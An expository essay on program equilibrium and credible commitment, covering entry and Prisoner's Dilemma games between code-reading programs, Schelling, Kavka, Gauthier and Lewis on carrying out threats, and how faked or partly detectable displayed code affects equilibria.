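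In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the copy-checking program punishes by defecting, as any selfish player would. Surprisingly, it cooperates with a copy of itself, even though its owner could get 3 by defecting against that copy. In the entry game, the owner would want to drop the punishment clause instead.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining and deterrence first published in 1960, distinguishes threats, warnings and promises. A "threat" is an announcement that one will do something one would prefer not to do when the time comes. A "warning" is an announcement of what one would do anyway, and a "promise" is, roughly, a commitment that the other side welcomes. In these terms, the copy-checking program contains a warning and a promise but no threat, while an incumbent's program that fights entry contains a threat.

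*Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) gives an example in which a party needs to commit only to a reward. Two parties in a coalition vote on two laws in turn, and each law needs both parties' support. Each party badly wants one of the laws and would slightly prefer the other to fail. Each gets 3 if both laws pass and 1 if both fail. If only one passes, the party that wanted it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Party 1 votes first, on the law that party 2 wants. If party 1 supports it, party 2 will do better by voting down the other law (4 rather than 3), so party 1 doesn't support it and both laws fail. If party 2 can commit to supporting the second law when party 1 has supported the first, party 1 chooses between 3 and 1, and both laws pass. Party 2 doesn't need to commit to retaliating, because it would vote against the second law anyway if party 1 had blocked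 the first.

In other games, both clauses must be binding. In one of Schelling's examples, a leader chooses X or Y, then a responder chooses A or B. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Responder chooses A | Responder chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses X** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Leader chooses Y** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |

A free responder would answer X with A and Y with B. The leader therefore chooses X, and the responder gets 2. If the responder binds himself only to the threat of answering X with B, the leader gets 1 from X and 0 from Y. The leader still chooses X, and the responder has to carry out the threat and gets 1. If the responder binds himself only to the promise of answering Y with A, the leader gets 5 from X and 4 from Y, and again chooses X. If the responder binds himself to both, as he can with a program that contains both clauses, the leader gets 1 from X and 4 from Y.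 The leader then chooses Y, and each player gets 4.

### The entry game played by programs

The entry game has more than one program equilibrium, and a few simple programs are enough to show this. The entrant can submit either of two programs:

- *Enter* ignores the incumbent's code and enters.
- *Look First* runs the incumbent's program with its own text as input. If the result is "fight", it stays out. If the result is "accommodate", it enters.

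The incumbent can submit one of three:

- *Fight* fights any entrant.
- *Accommodate* accommodates any entrant.
- *Exempt* compares the entrant's text with the text of *Enter*. If they match, it accommodates. Otherwise it fights.

The entrant's payoff comes first.

| | *Fight* | *Accommodate* | *Exempt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Enter*** | -1, -1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| ***Look First*** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

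*Look First* and *Fight* are a program equilibrium. The incumbent gets 2, the most it can get in this game. The entrant gets 0, and no other program would do better, because any program that enters against *Fight* gets -1. The threat keeps the entrant out even though the two firms meet only once.

Game theorists also distrust the threat in the ordinary entry game because a plan to fight never does better than a plan to accommodate, and does worse if the entrant enters. This changes when programs read each other, because the entrant's action can then depend on the incumbent's code. Against *Look First*, the incumbent gets 2 with *Fight* and only 1 with *Accommodate*.

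*Enter* and *Accommodate* also form an equilibrium. The entrant gets 1, its highest possible payoff. The incumbent also gets 1 and would get -1 if it switched to *Fight*, because *Enter* would enter anyway. Here it is the entrant that benefits from a binding commitment, since a threat can't change what its program does.

Arieli and colleagues note the same problem in their voting example. If both parties commit at the same time, there is one equilibrium in which both laws pass and another in which both fail.

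If each owner hopes for the equilibrium that favours his own side, they may submit *Enter* and *Fight*, and both lose 1. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes such a failure in an imagined society where the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. When people bargain face to face, whoever says them first wins. When they bargain by letter, a buyer and a seller may each sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling adds that a person known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, since nobody can deter him by committing first. An owner who submits *Enter* deliberately puts himself in this position.

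In the table, *Exempt* does at least as well as either of the incumbent's other programs, whatever the entrant submits. It matches *Fight* against *Look First* and avoids a pointless price war against *Enter*. But an entrant who expects *Exempt* will submit *Enter* and get 1 instead of 0, which leaves the incumbent with 1 instead of 2. The exception rewards the defiance the threat was meant to prevent. Schelling warns that any loophole the threatened side can see makes a threat less credible, and the exception in *Exempt* is such a loophole.

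### Schelling on giving up a choice

The idea that a player can gain by losing the ability to choose is older than program games. In the 1956 essay, Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener, he has no reason to do so, either before or after the other side acts. But he has a reason to bind himself to it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself.

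Schelling distinguishes a threat, which fixes how a player will respond, from an ordinary commitment, which fixes what a player will do, like a buyer's final offer. He therefore calls a threat a commitment to a strategy for second move. A program that reads the other side's code is a written strategy of this sort. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, trace the idea from Schelling through Nigel Howard to Tennenholtz and to Kalai and colleagues. They note that Schelling isn't entirely clear about whether his players move in turn or at the same time. In a program game, the owners move at the same time, but their programs still respond to each other.

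Schelling also describes how to delegate a commitment to an agent. A board of directors can authorise its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house. If the seller knows that the directors can't meet again for several months, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Kalai and colleagues credit Schelling with this observation and describe an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the player.

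The agent can also be someone with interests of his own. In another of Schelling's examples, one player, the mover, goes left or right, and a principal then replies up or down. The table lists, in order, the payoffs of the mover, the principal and an agent the principal might hire.

| | Reply up | Reply down |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 3, 5, 2 | 4, 0, 1 |
| **Right** | 2, 0, 1 | 5, 1, 0 |

If the principal replies himself, he answers left with up and right with down, so the mover goes right and gets 5, and the principal gets 1. The agent does better by replying up in both cases. If the principal permanently hands the reply over to the agent, the mover gets 3 from left and 2 from right, so the mover goes left and the principal gets 5. Even if the principal has to pay the agent's 2 out of that 5, he keeps 3.

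If an agent gains by carrying out a threat, the threat passes the ordinary credibility test. A program has no payoffs, so its threat can't pass the test for that reason. The program is more like an agent with fixed instructions.

Schelling thinks that a threat should leave as little as possible to judgment. If its terms are vague, both sides will look for an excuse to avoid the punishment when the time comes, and the threatened side knows this in advance. His example is an American agency that said in 1950 it would give larger allotments of Marshall Plan aid to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The agency had not yet fixed the basic allotments, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was not very believable. A program has to state its test exactly. The copy-checking program requires every character to match, which is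 arbitrary but leaves no room for argument.

Binding oneself is useless if the other side doesn't know about it. Schelling points out that words are not enough, since a threatener has to supply evidence that the commitment exists. A threatener can show someone a loaded gun, but he can't prove over the telephone that he has one. Schelling also notes that some trucks carry signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock system. The driver can't open the lock, and the sign lets robbers know that threatening him is pointless.

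The best-known illustration is the doomsday machine, a device that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined around 1960. It would automatically destroy all human life if its sensors detected a nuclear attack on the country that had built it. No government would choose that response once the attack had happened, but the threat would still deter attacks because the machine would carry it out without a government's decision. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds such a machine but delays announcing it, so the machine fails to prevent an attack and goes off.

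Schelling reports a proposal from the early years of the atomic bomb that works in a similar way. Some journalists had speculated that a certain number of atomic explosions, n, would destroy the earth's atmosphere. Someone suggested openly setting off n - 1 bombs, so that whoever used the next one would destroy everybody, including himself.

Game theorists have disagreed about what a commitment can achieve if the other side can't see it. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Katz and Shapiro that hiring an agent in secret cannot really change the equilibrium of a game. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that secret hiring can change the payoffs drastically if the players accept only perfect equilibria.

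### Is the threat still irrational?

One might object that a program only automates a foolish act. Once the entrant is in, a price war costs the incumbent 2 and brings it nothing, so it seems no more sensible for a program to start one than for a manager to.

The incumbent chooses a program before it knows what the entrant will do, so the choice should be judged by what the incumbent can expect from each program. The decision to commit is a move in a larger game that contains the entry game. The objection is wrong because it assumes the incumbent chooses the price war after the entry.

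This larger game doesn't require computers. Suppose that, before the entrant decides, the incumbent can publicly sign a contract that makes it pay 3 if it ever accommodates. After an entry, accommodating would give it 1 - 3 = -2 and fighting would give it -1, so it would fight. The entrant foresees this and stays out. The incumbent therefore gets 2 if it signs and 1 if it doesn't, so it signs. Every step is in the incumbent's interest at the time, and it never pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would work. A program has the same effect as an unlimited penalty, since it removes the option of accommodating.

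Schelling describes all such commitments as a player's visible and irreversible reduction of some of his own payoffs. In one of his games, a player gets 2 without a commitment and 5 with one. Schelling expands the game to include the choice of whether to commit, which gives one player 12 strategies and the other 8. He then removes every strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, and repeats this with the strategies that are left. The first player's surviving strategy is to commit. Schelling notes that this procedure matches working back from the last move, so the commitment passes the same test that the bare threat fails.

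Arieli and colleagues apply subgame perfection to a larger game of this kind. The players take turns committing to actions, each seeing the earlier commitments, and a mediator enforces the commitments when the original game is played. The order of commitment determines the outcome in the entry game. If the incumbent commits first, it commits to fighting and the entrant stays out. If the entrant commits first, it commits to entering and the incumbent accommodates.

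They prove that in every two-player game of this type, some order of commitments leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players. In this order, players commit one branch of the game at a time, and to later decisions before earlier ones. Some four-player games have no order that guarantees an efficient outcome. Owners who submit programs at the same time have no such order, so the entry game keeps both of its equilibria.

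Committing can still be a mistake. Suppose the incumbent thinks the entrant will submit *Look First* with probability r and *Enter* otherwise. *Accommodate* gives the incumbent 1 either way. *Fight* gives it 2r - (1 - r) = 3r - 1 on average, which is more than 1 only if r is above 2/3. This threshold equals the discount factor the incumbent needed in the repeated game, because in both cases it weighs a loss of 2 against a gain of 1. If a price war cost it 100, r would have to be above 101/102.

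The loss from punishing therefore still matters when the owner chooses which program to submit. Schelling makes a similar point when he allows for mistakes, since a threat that might be ignored is riskier for the player who would lose more by carrying it out. But the owner weighs this loss only once, before the entrant acts. Whether an owner who could still stop the program should let it run is a separate question.

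### What the threat depends on instead

The program's threat works without any later incentive to punish, but only under four conditions.

1. The code shown is the code that runs. The entrant stays out because of the text that its program reads. If the incumbent could show *Fight* and run *Accommodate*, the text would be no evidence that a price war would follow, and an entrant who suspected this would enter.

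2. The other side reads the code correctly. If the entrant's program takes *Fight* for *Accommodate*, it enters, and both firms lose 1 in a price war that neither of them wanted.

3. Nobody can override the program's output. If a manager can call off the price war after the entrant has come in, there is a decision to make and a subgame begins there. The manager's best choice is to accommodate. Schelling sees the same weakness in commitments that rest on a contract with a third party, because the other side can pay the third party to cancel it.

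4. Nobody can change the code after the other side has read it. An incumbent who could replace *Fight* with *Accommodate* after the entry would be in the same position as an incumbent without a program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the owner of a copy-checking program could wait until the other program had found a match and decided to cooperate, then substitute a program that defects, and get 3 instead of 2.

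## If someone can still reconsider, will the threat be carried out?

Suppose the incumbent submits *Fight*, the program that fights any entrant, but a manager can still change the output from "fight" to "accommodate" after the entrant comes in. The incumbent gets -1 if the program runs and 1 if the manager overrides it, so he overrides it. An entrant that knows about the override therefore enters and gets 1 instead of 0. The incumbent also gets 1, the same as it would with no program.

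If a manager can override the program, the threat is credible only if the manager would choose to carry it out. If the incumbent meets a new entrant in every period, and each entrant can see whether earlier managers overrode the program, the manager lets it run only if the discount factor is at least 2/3, as in the repeated entry game. If the firms meet only once, the coded threat is no more credible than a spoken one.

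An incumbent that can hide an override loses nothing by having one, whichever program the entrant submits. Against *Look First*, the entrant's program that runs the incumbent's code before deciding, the incumbent gets 2 with or without the override. Against *Enter*, which enters regardless, it gets 1 with the override instead of -1. The entrant's owner can work this out, so he has good reason to think an override is likely. If he thinks a manager can step in with probability s, entering is worth s - (1 - s) = 2s - 1 to him, so he submits *Enter* when s is above 1/2.

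This assumes that the manager does whatever is best for him at that moment. He might instead reason that he should stick to the threat because it was a good plan. If a rational person can do that, an owner could keep his override and still make a believable threat. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, at first in connection with nuclear weapons.

### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

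Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It must really intend to do so, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. Yet if the attack came, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. His argument has three premises:

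1. Forming the intention to retaliate will very probably prevent a disaster, with only a small risk that the nation ends up retaliating.
2. When so much harm and injustice is at stake, one should do whatever has the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities).
3. If the attack came, it would be wrong to retaliate.

It follows that the nation should form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Anyone who thinks that intending a wrong act is always wrong will reject the second premise. Kavka replies that this principle judges an intention only by the act intended, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. A few years later, the philosopher David Gauthier rejected the third premise, at least where the question is what is rational.

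Kavka's version concerns morality. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) points out a parallel paradox about serving one's own ends, whatever they are. In the entry game, the incumbent would benefit from intending to fight if the entrant could read its intentions, but it would not benefit from fighting.

Kavka argues that even when it would be right to intend to retaliate, a rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention. A rational agent's intentions depend on his own view of the reasons for the act, and he knows that the reasons are against retaliating. If he pledges to retaliate, he is only trying to form the intention. To succeed, he would first have to change himself, perhaps through a programme of re-education that left him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares this altered future self to two other "retaliation-agents"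 from deterrence theory, people with a strong wish to punish the offence and machines that retaliate automatically.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) removes the threat and the moral question. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, and you are then free not to drink.

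The obvious plan is to intend to drink and change your mind in the morning, but someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out the usual ways of binding oneself. You may not hire a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, sign away your fortune to a political party you dislike, or have a hypnotist implant the intention. Kavka's reasoning runs as follows:

1. You can't intend an act if you expect to have no reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
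2. By the afternoon, the money is in your account or it isn't, and drinking only makes you ill.
3. You will therefore have no reason to drink, and you know this at midnight.

So you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, even though forming it would earn you a million dollars. The first step would fail if an intention were a command you give yourself, since you could then watch the clock and give the command at midnight. But Kavka thinks that intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. One could also reject the move from the second step to the third. Perhaps you do have a reason to drink, because drinking is part of a plan that made you rich.

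The owner with an override is in a similar position to someone facing the toxin puzzle. The scanner corresponds to the entrant's program, which reads what the incumbent will do, and the hitman corresponds to a contract that makes accommodating expensive. But if you succeed in the toxin puzzle, you still face the unpleasant act, whereas an incumbent whose threat succeeds never has to fight.

### Does a good plan justify carrying it out?

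In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a plan, it is rational to carry it out. As he later restated the view, it comes to this:

1. It is rational to make a threat if the expected result is better than that of any alternative, counting both the chance that the threat fails and the cost of carrying it out.
2. If it was rational to adopt a plan, and neither the circumstances nor one's judgment of the earlier reasoning has changed, it is rational to do what the plan requires.
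3. The failure of a threat is one of the possibilities that the plan took into account.

Suppose the incumbent thinks there is a 90% chance that its threat will keep the entrant out. Threatening then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 - 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, compared with 1 for accommodating. Now suppose the entrant comes in anyway. On Gauthier's 1984 view, the manager should leave the program running and accept the payoff of -1, because he knew this might happen and the plan was still the best available.

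Lewis rejects the second premise. He thinks the manager can, without contradiction, be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it, because these are different acts: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He adds that an intention that was right to form might still cause the wrong act.

Lewis also supplies an argument for Gauthier's side. To give yourself an intention, you must give yourself something that will move you to act on it, and that looks like a desire. Acting on the intention then satisfies the desire, so it seems rational. Lewis replies that if the new desire clashes with everything else you want, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense. A manager who has made himself want a price war gets what he wants when he fights, but he does badly by his other aims.

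In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) agrees with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the threatener will follow through. For them, the 1.7 is the value of a threat from someone who cannot override it.

### Making oneself irrational

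Someone who agrees with Lewis can still say that one would benefit from becoming the kind of person who carries out threats. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) attributes this reply to an unnamed objector. Gauthier says the objector might be Derek Parfit and cites Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The objector holds that an act is rational only if, of the acts available at the time, it makes the agent's life go best from then on. But changing how one reasons is also an act, and its effect on other people may make it worthwhile. So it can be rational to make oneself irrational, for example by acquiring the false belief that one has good reason to retaliate.

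Gauthier objects that such a theory requires a rational person to outwit her own rationality. In the toxin puzzle, suppose you could have yourself tied to a couch before midnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight in the morning. If the donor accepted this as an intention to drink, even the objector would agree that a million dollars was worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Gauthier says it must then be better to decide to drink and sleep in your own bed.

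This works only if making up your mind is enough. Kavka's point is that a decision, unlike the time lock, doesn't control what happens in the morning. Gauthier accepts that the objector's position is not strictly inconsistent, but complains that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when another account is available.

The disagreement is about what makes an act rational. The objector compares acts with beliefs. A false belief may improve your life and still be false, and an act may likewise come from a disposition that benefits you and still be a mistake. Gauthier rejects the comparison. A belief can be judged by whether it is true, however it was formed, but he sees no such independent standard for particular acts. He judges a method of deliberating by how well one's life goes with it, including the offers and bargains it makes possible, and calls an act rational if the best method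 selects it.

### What Gauthier changed

In 1994 Gauthier kept this general approach but no longer defended carrying out threats. He held that people should follow through on a commitment only if, when the time comes to act, they expect to do at least as well by following through as they would have done had they made no such commitment.

His main example is two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would each do better harvesting together than alone. The farmer whose crops ripen first promises to return the other's help, although he is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by keeping his word. Returning the help takes work, but he is still better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone. The promise therefore passes the test and he should keep it. The other farmer can expect this, so she helps him. Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin for the same reason,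 since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

Someone who can still reconsider has no reason to carry out a threat that failed to deter if doing so would leave them worse off. In the entry game, once a rival has entered, the incumbent gets -1 if it fights and 1 if it accommodates, so it should accommodate. Since it knows this beforehand, it can't sincerely threaten to fight.

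Gauthier explains the difference by what each person learns. When the other farmer helps, the promise has worked as intended. When the entrant comes in, the incumbent learns that making the threat has left it worse off than staying silent would have, even if the threat was a reasonable gamble. Fighting now would mean ignoring that knowledge.

Suppose two owners submit copy-checking programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can change his own program's action just before it takes effect. Both programs are about to cooperate. An owner who considers only what he can still gain will switch to defection, which gives him 3 instead of 2. An owner who follows Gauthier's 1994 test compares 2 with the 0 he would have got without any commitment, and leaves his program alone. If the owners follow this test, they will still cooperate when they can override their programs, but an incumbent who follows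 it in the entry game will not carry out his threat.

The test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, after you have helped me, chance decides whether returning the help leaves me with 8 (probability 0.8) or 0. If you don't help, I get 5. Promising to return your help whatever happens is worth 6.4 to me on average. But if I am unlucky, I get 0, which is less than the 5 I would have had without the promise, so under the test I should break it. The only promise I can sincerely make is therefore to return your help if I am lucky. That promise is worth 8 to you, and you can get 9 by not helping, so you don't help.

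Gauthier responds by letting people commit to general policies as well as single acts. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating against competitors that cut their prices. In a particular case, retaliation may cost the firm more than it brings in, even counting the effect on its reputation. Retaliating is still rational if the firm is better off than it would have been without the policy. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* describes Gauthier's 1994 theory as covering only assurances, but allowing policies means it also covers some threats.

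The change matters for Selten's chain store, which loses by fighting in the last of its 20 towns. Suppose it has a policy of always fighting, and only the last competitor enters. If it fights, it ends up with 19 × 5 = 95, compared with 40 if it had never had the policy. Under Gauthier's test it should therefore fight in town 20, whereas under backward induction it should cooperate. The policy still passes the test after 12 entries, because the chain gets 8 × 5 = 40 from the other towns, but after 13 it gets only 35 and should stop fighting.

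A policy of carrying out threats cannot support what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed. If a price war in town 20 cost the chain 100, fighting would leave it with -5, so it would not fight, and a rational competitor would not expect it to. Gauthier also suspects that threats may not be rational among fully rational people, since the best reply to someone with a policy of threatening may be a policy of resisting threats. The entrant that submits *Enter* follows a policy of resisting.

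Gauthier admits that his revised account still leaves a rational agent worse off in some situations, because she can't make an apocalyptic threat even when it would save her from serious misfortune. His own theory is therefore also self-defeating, though less so than the objector's theory he criticized for this. When one firm threatens another only once, he now agrees with Kavka that a rational incumbent will not fight and cannot sincerely intend to.

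### Owners, fixed programs and programs that deliberate

None of this affects a fixed program such as *Fight*, because it never compares payoffs. Lewis lists automatic retaliation among the cases where the paradox doesn't arise, and Gauthier's opponents would agree that using his time lock is rational.

The dispute does affect an owner with an override and a program that reasons about whether to follow its own punishment clause. Suppose a program called *Reconsider* reads the entrant's code, reaches the instruction to fight, and then calculates the incumbent's payoff from each action now that the entrant is in. The payoff is -1 for fighting and 1 for accommodating, so it accommodates. *Look First* runs *Reconsider*, gets the result "accommodate", and enters.

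The table shows what an agent that can reconsider would do if it accepted each view and had not altered itself beforehand.

| View the agent accepts | Lets the copy-checking program cooperate? | Fights a single entrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka, Lewis and the objector who may be Parfit | No | No |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes, if the threat was a good gamble |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Yes | No, unless fighting belongs to a policy that has paid overall |

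Only the 1984 view makes the threat believable between two firms that meet once and never threaten anyone else. On the views in the first row, the entrant should believe the threat only if the incumbent has changed itself in the way Kavka describes and will stay changed. An agent that can edit its own code could do this by deleting the step where it reconsiders, which would make it a fixed program like *Fight*.

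The entrant doesn't need to know whether Gauthier or Lewis is right to predict what the incumbent will do. If the incumbent's program applies Gauthier's 1984 rule, it will fight, even if Lewis is correct that fighting is a mistake. When the displayed text contains the program's whole method of deliberating, and nobody can change it, running the program shows what it will do. *Look First* will get the result "fight" and stay out.

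It is harder to judge whether a human manager, or an agent that can revise its method after the entrant has read it, will carry out a threat. The entrant needs evidence of how the agent will reason about payoffs of -1 and 1 after the threat has failed. Evidence that the agent was sincere when it made the threat is not enough, because a sincere agent can change its mind. The entrant therefore needs more than Kavka's scanner, which has to establish only what you intend at midnight.

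Even present intentions are hard to detect. Kavka assumes a perfect scanner, but Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detection at roughly 70 to 80%, both for recognising true statements of intention and for catching false ones. Suppose the entrant has a test that is right 75% of the time in both directions, and applies it directly to whether the manager will let the price war happen. Before the test, the entrant thinks this has probability q. If the result is "will fight", the probability rises to

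0.75q / (0.75q + 0.25(1 - q)) = 3q / (2q + 1).

The entrant stays out if this probability is above 1/2, which requires q to be above 1/4. An entrant that starts at q = 0.5 updates to 0.75 and stays out. An entrant that starts at q = 0.1, because it thinks rational managers almost never follow through, updates only to 0.25 and enters.

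## What happens if the displayed code can be faked?

In the program games described so far, each program reads the text that will actually run. Suppose instead that each owner submits a displayed text, which the other side's program reads, and a running text, which chooses the action. If the two differ, the owner has faked his code.

### When faking is free

Suppose first that faking doesn't lower a player's payoff and nobody can detect it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both owners display the copy-checking program. Player 1 also runs it, but player 2 runs a program that always defects. Player 1's program compares player 2's displayed code with its own, finds a match and cooperates. Player 2 gets 3 and player 1 gets -1. Player 1's owner can foresee this, so he fakes too. Both owners then display the copy-checking program but run one that defects, and each gets 0.

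The punishment clause checks only what the other side displays. A faker displays exactly the text that the clause accepts, so the clause never punishes a faker.

In the entry game, every incumbent displays *Fight*, because that text is the most likely to keep an entrant out. Incumbents that will fight and incumbents that will accommodate display the same text, so an entrant learns nothing from it about what will follow entry. Displaying *Fight* then deters entry no better than announcing a price war. Game theorists call messages that bind nobody and don't directly change anyone's payoffs "cheap talk".

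If code can be faked freely, the entrant can fake its code too. The incumbent's program *Exempt* accommodates an entrant whose text matches *Enter* and fights everyone else. An entrant can display *Enter* while running *Look First*, which then does a trial run of the incumbent's program with the displayed text as input. Against *Exempt*, the trial run shows that the incumbent will accommodate, so the entrant comes in and gets 1. Against *Fight*, it stays out and gets 0, whereas an entrant committed to entering would get -1.

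### Undetectable deviations

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Colomban Duclaux and colleagues, contains a general result that covers free faking. In its model of partial transparency, a program receives a belief about the opponent's program instead of its text. The belief assigns a probability to each permitted program, such as 90% to the copy-checking program and 10% to a program that always defects. A "transparency map" determines which belief the opponent's program receives for each program an owner might submit.

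If the map always puts 100% on the program the owner submitted, the model is Tennenholtz's program game. If the map produces the same belief whatever the owner submits, nobody learns anything from it, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

Between these extremes, it matters whether an owner can change what his program does without changing what the other side learns. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π the player might submit, every belief μ it might receive and every action x, there is a permitted program ρ such that:

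1. the opponent's program receives the same belief whether the player submits π or ρ, and
2. ρ plays x when it receives μ.

Free faking fits this definition if we count the displayed text and the running text together as one program. The other side's belief depends only on the displayed text, so the owner can keep that text and replace the running text with one that always plays x without changing that belief.

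The other side may learn a good deal about a program and still be unable to detect deviations. Suppose a reader can tell who wrote a program and how long it is, but each author has written both a cooperative and a defecting program of every length. Knowing the author and length then doesn't help the reader predict what the program will do. For all deviations to go undetected, each group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for every action. With eight permitted programs and two actions, a reader who could sort the programs into more than four groups would therefore be able to detect some deviations.

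The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither owner randomises over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The proof is short:

1. Take a program equilibrium in which player 1's program plays a₁ and player 2's program plays a₂.
2. Let x be player 1's best action against a₂. By the definition, player 1 could submit a program ρ that looks the same to player 2's program and plays x.
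3. Player 2's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play a₂.
4. Player 1 would then get the payoff from x against a₂. Since nobody gains by deviating from an equilibrium, a₁ must already pay at least as much, so a₁ is a best reply to a₂.
5. The same argument shows that a₂ is a best reply to a₁, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the base game.
6. Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game remains available through programs that ignore their input.

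Steps 1 to 4 require only that player 1 can deviate undetectably, so they also apply when one side can fake its code and the other can't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner who can fake his code defects in any equilibrium. The other owner can always get at least 0 by defecting, so he won't accept -1 for cooperating. Both defect, even though one of them has displayed his real code and would have been willing to cooperate.

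In the entry game, truthfully displayed programs could sustain an agreement in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would have accommodated it. Faking rules this agreement out, because the entrant could display the agreed program, run one that enters, and get 1 instead of 0.

### The empty threat survives the theorem

The theorem doesn't rule out the incumbent's threat, because "stay out, fight" is a Nash equilibrium of the entry game. The table shows the game when each firm chooses its plan without seeing the other's, with the entrant's payoff listed first.

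| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | -1, -1 | 1, 1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, "enter, accommodate" and "stay out, fight". If faking is free, the entrant may submit a program that stays out whatever it reads while the incumbent runs *Fight*, and neither gains by changing alone. The displayed code has no effect here, since the entrant stays out only because its owner already expects a price war.

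Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium if the incumbent can choose its running code after the entrant has come in. The incumbent will then run *Accommodate*, just as a manager with an override would, which leaves only "enter, accommodate". If the incumbent has to fix its running code before entry, subgame perfection can't rule out the threat.

Even then, the incumbent has little reason to run *Fight*. If faking the display doesn't lower its payoff, an incumbent that displays *Fight* gets 2 against *Look First* whichever program it runs. Against *Enter*, it gets 1 if it runs *Accommodate* and -1 if it runs *Fight*. Displaying *Fight* while running *Accommodate* is therefore never worse than running *Fight*, and it is better against *Enter*. Game theorists distrust the spoken threat in the ordinary entry game for the same reason.

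### Fakes that a reader sometimes catches

Faking code usually carries some risk. Suppose each program tests the other side's displayed code before acting. The test detects a fake with probability p and never rejects genuine code. A program that detects a fake applies its punishment clause.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two honest owners of copy-checking programs get 2 each. If one of them displays the copy-checking program but runs a program that always defects, he gets 3 when the test misses the fake and 0 when it catches it. Honesty is at least as good when

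2 ≥ 3(1 - p) + 0p, that is, p ≥ (3 - 2)/(3 - 0) = 1/3.

The owners stay honest at p = 0.5, where faking is worth 1.5, but cooperation breaks down at p = 0.2, where faking is worth 2.4.

The grim trigger in the repeated game needs a discount factor δ of at least 1/3, which matches the threshold for p because both games put the same weights on the same payoffs. A player who defects against the grim trigger gets 3 in the first period and 0 in every later one. In the discounted average per period, the first period has weight 1 - δ and all the later ones together have weight δ, so defecting is worth 3(1 - δ), compared with 2 for cooperating. In the program game, a fake earns 3 with probability 1 - p and 0 with probability p, so it is worth 3(1 - p) on average. When p = δ, an immediate punishment that happens with probability p therefore deters defection as well as a certain punishment that starts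 one period later.

Oesterheld's simulating program can cooperate without checking its opponent no more than two thirds of the time, so it also has to catch at least one defector in three.

For the owners to cooperate, both programs must be good enough at detecting fakes. Suppose player 1's program catches half of all fakes but player 2's program catches only a fifth. Player 2 has no reason to fake, but player 1 can get 2.4 by faking. Player 2's owner foresees this and won't cooperate, so player 1 is worse off because player 2's test is weak.

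Agreeing to cooperate less often doesn't make faking easier to deter. If both programs cooperate with probability c, each owner gets 2c on average and a faker gets 3c(1 - p), so the condition is still p ≥ 1/3. A larger penalty would lower this threshold. The programs can't hold a player below 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each owner could leave a deposit F with a third party and lose it if the test catches them faking. The threshold then falls to 1/(3 + F), so with a deposit of 7, catching one fake in ten is enough.

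### Catching a bluff in the entry game

The entrant has to judge how likely it is that a displayed *Fight* is the program that will run. If it gives this probability b, the threat deters it when b is at least 1/2, by the same calculation as for an incumbent with a hidden override. The threshold of 1/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is instead the probability of detection needed to keep an owner honest.

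A test can raise b. Suppose the entrant thinks that a share h of the incumbents that display *Fight* really run it. If its test finds nothing wrong, the entrant's probability becomes

b = h / (h + (1 - h)(1 - p)).

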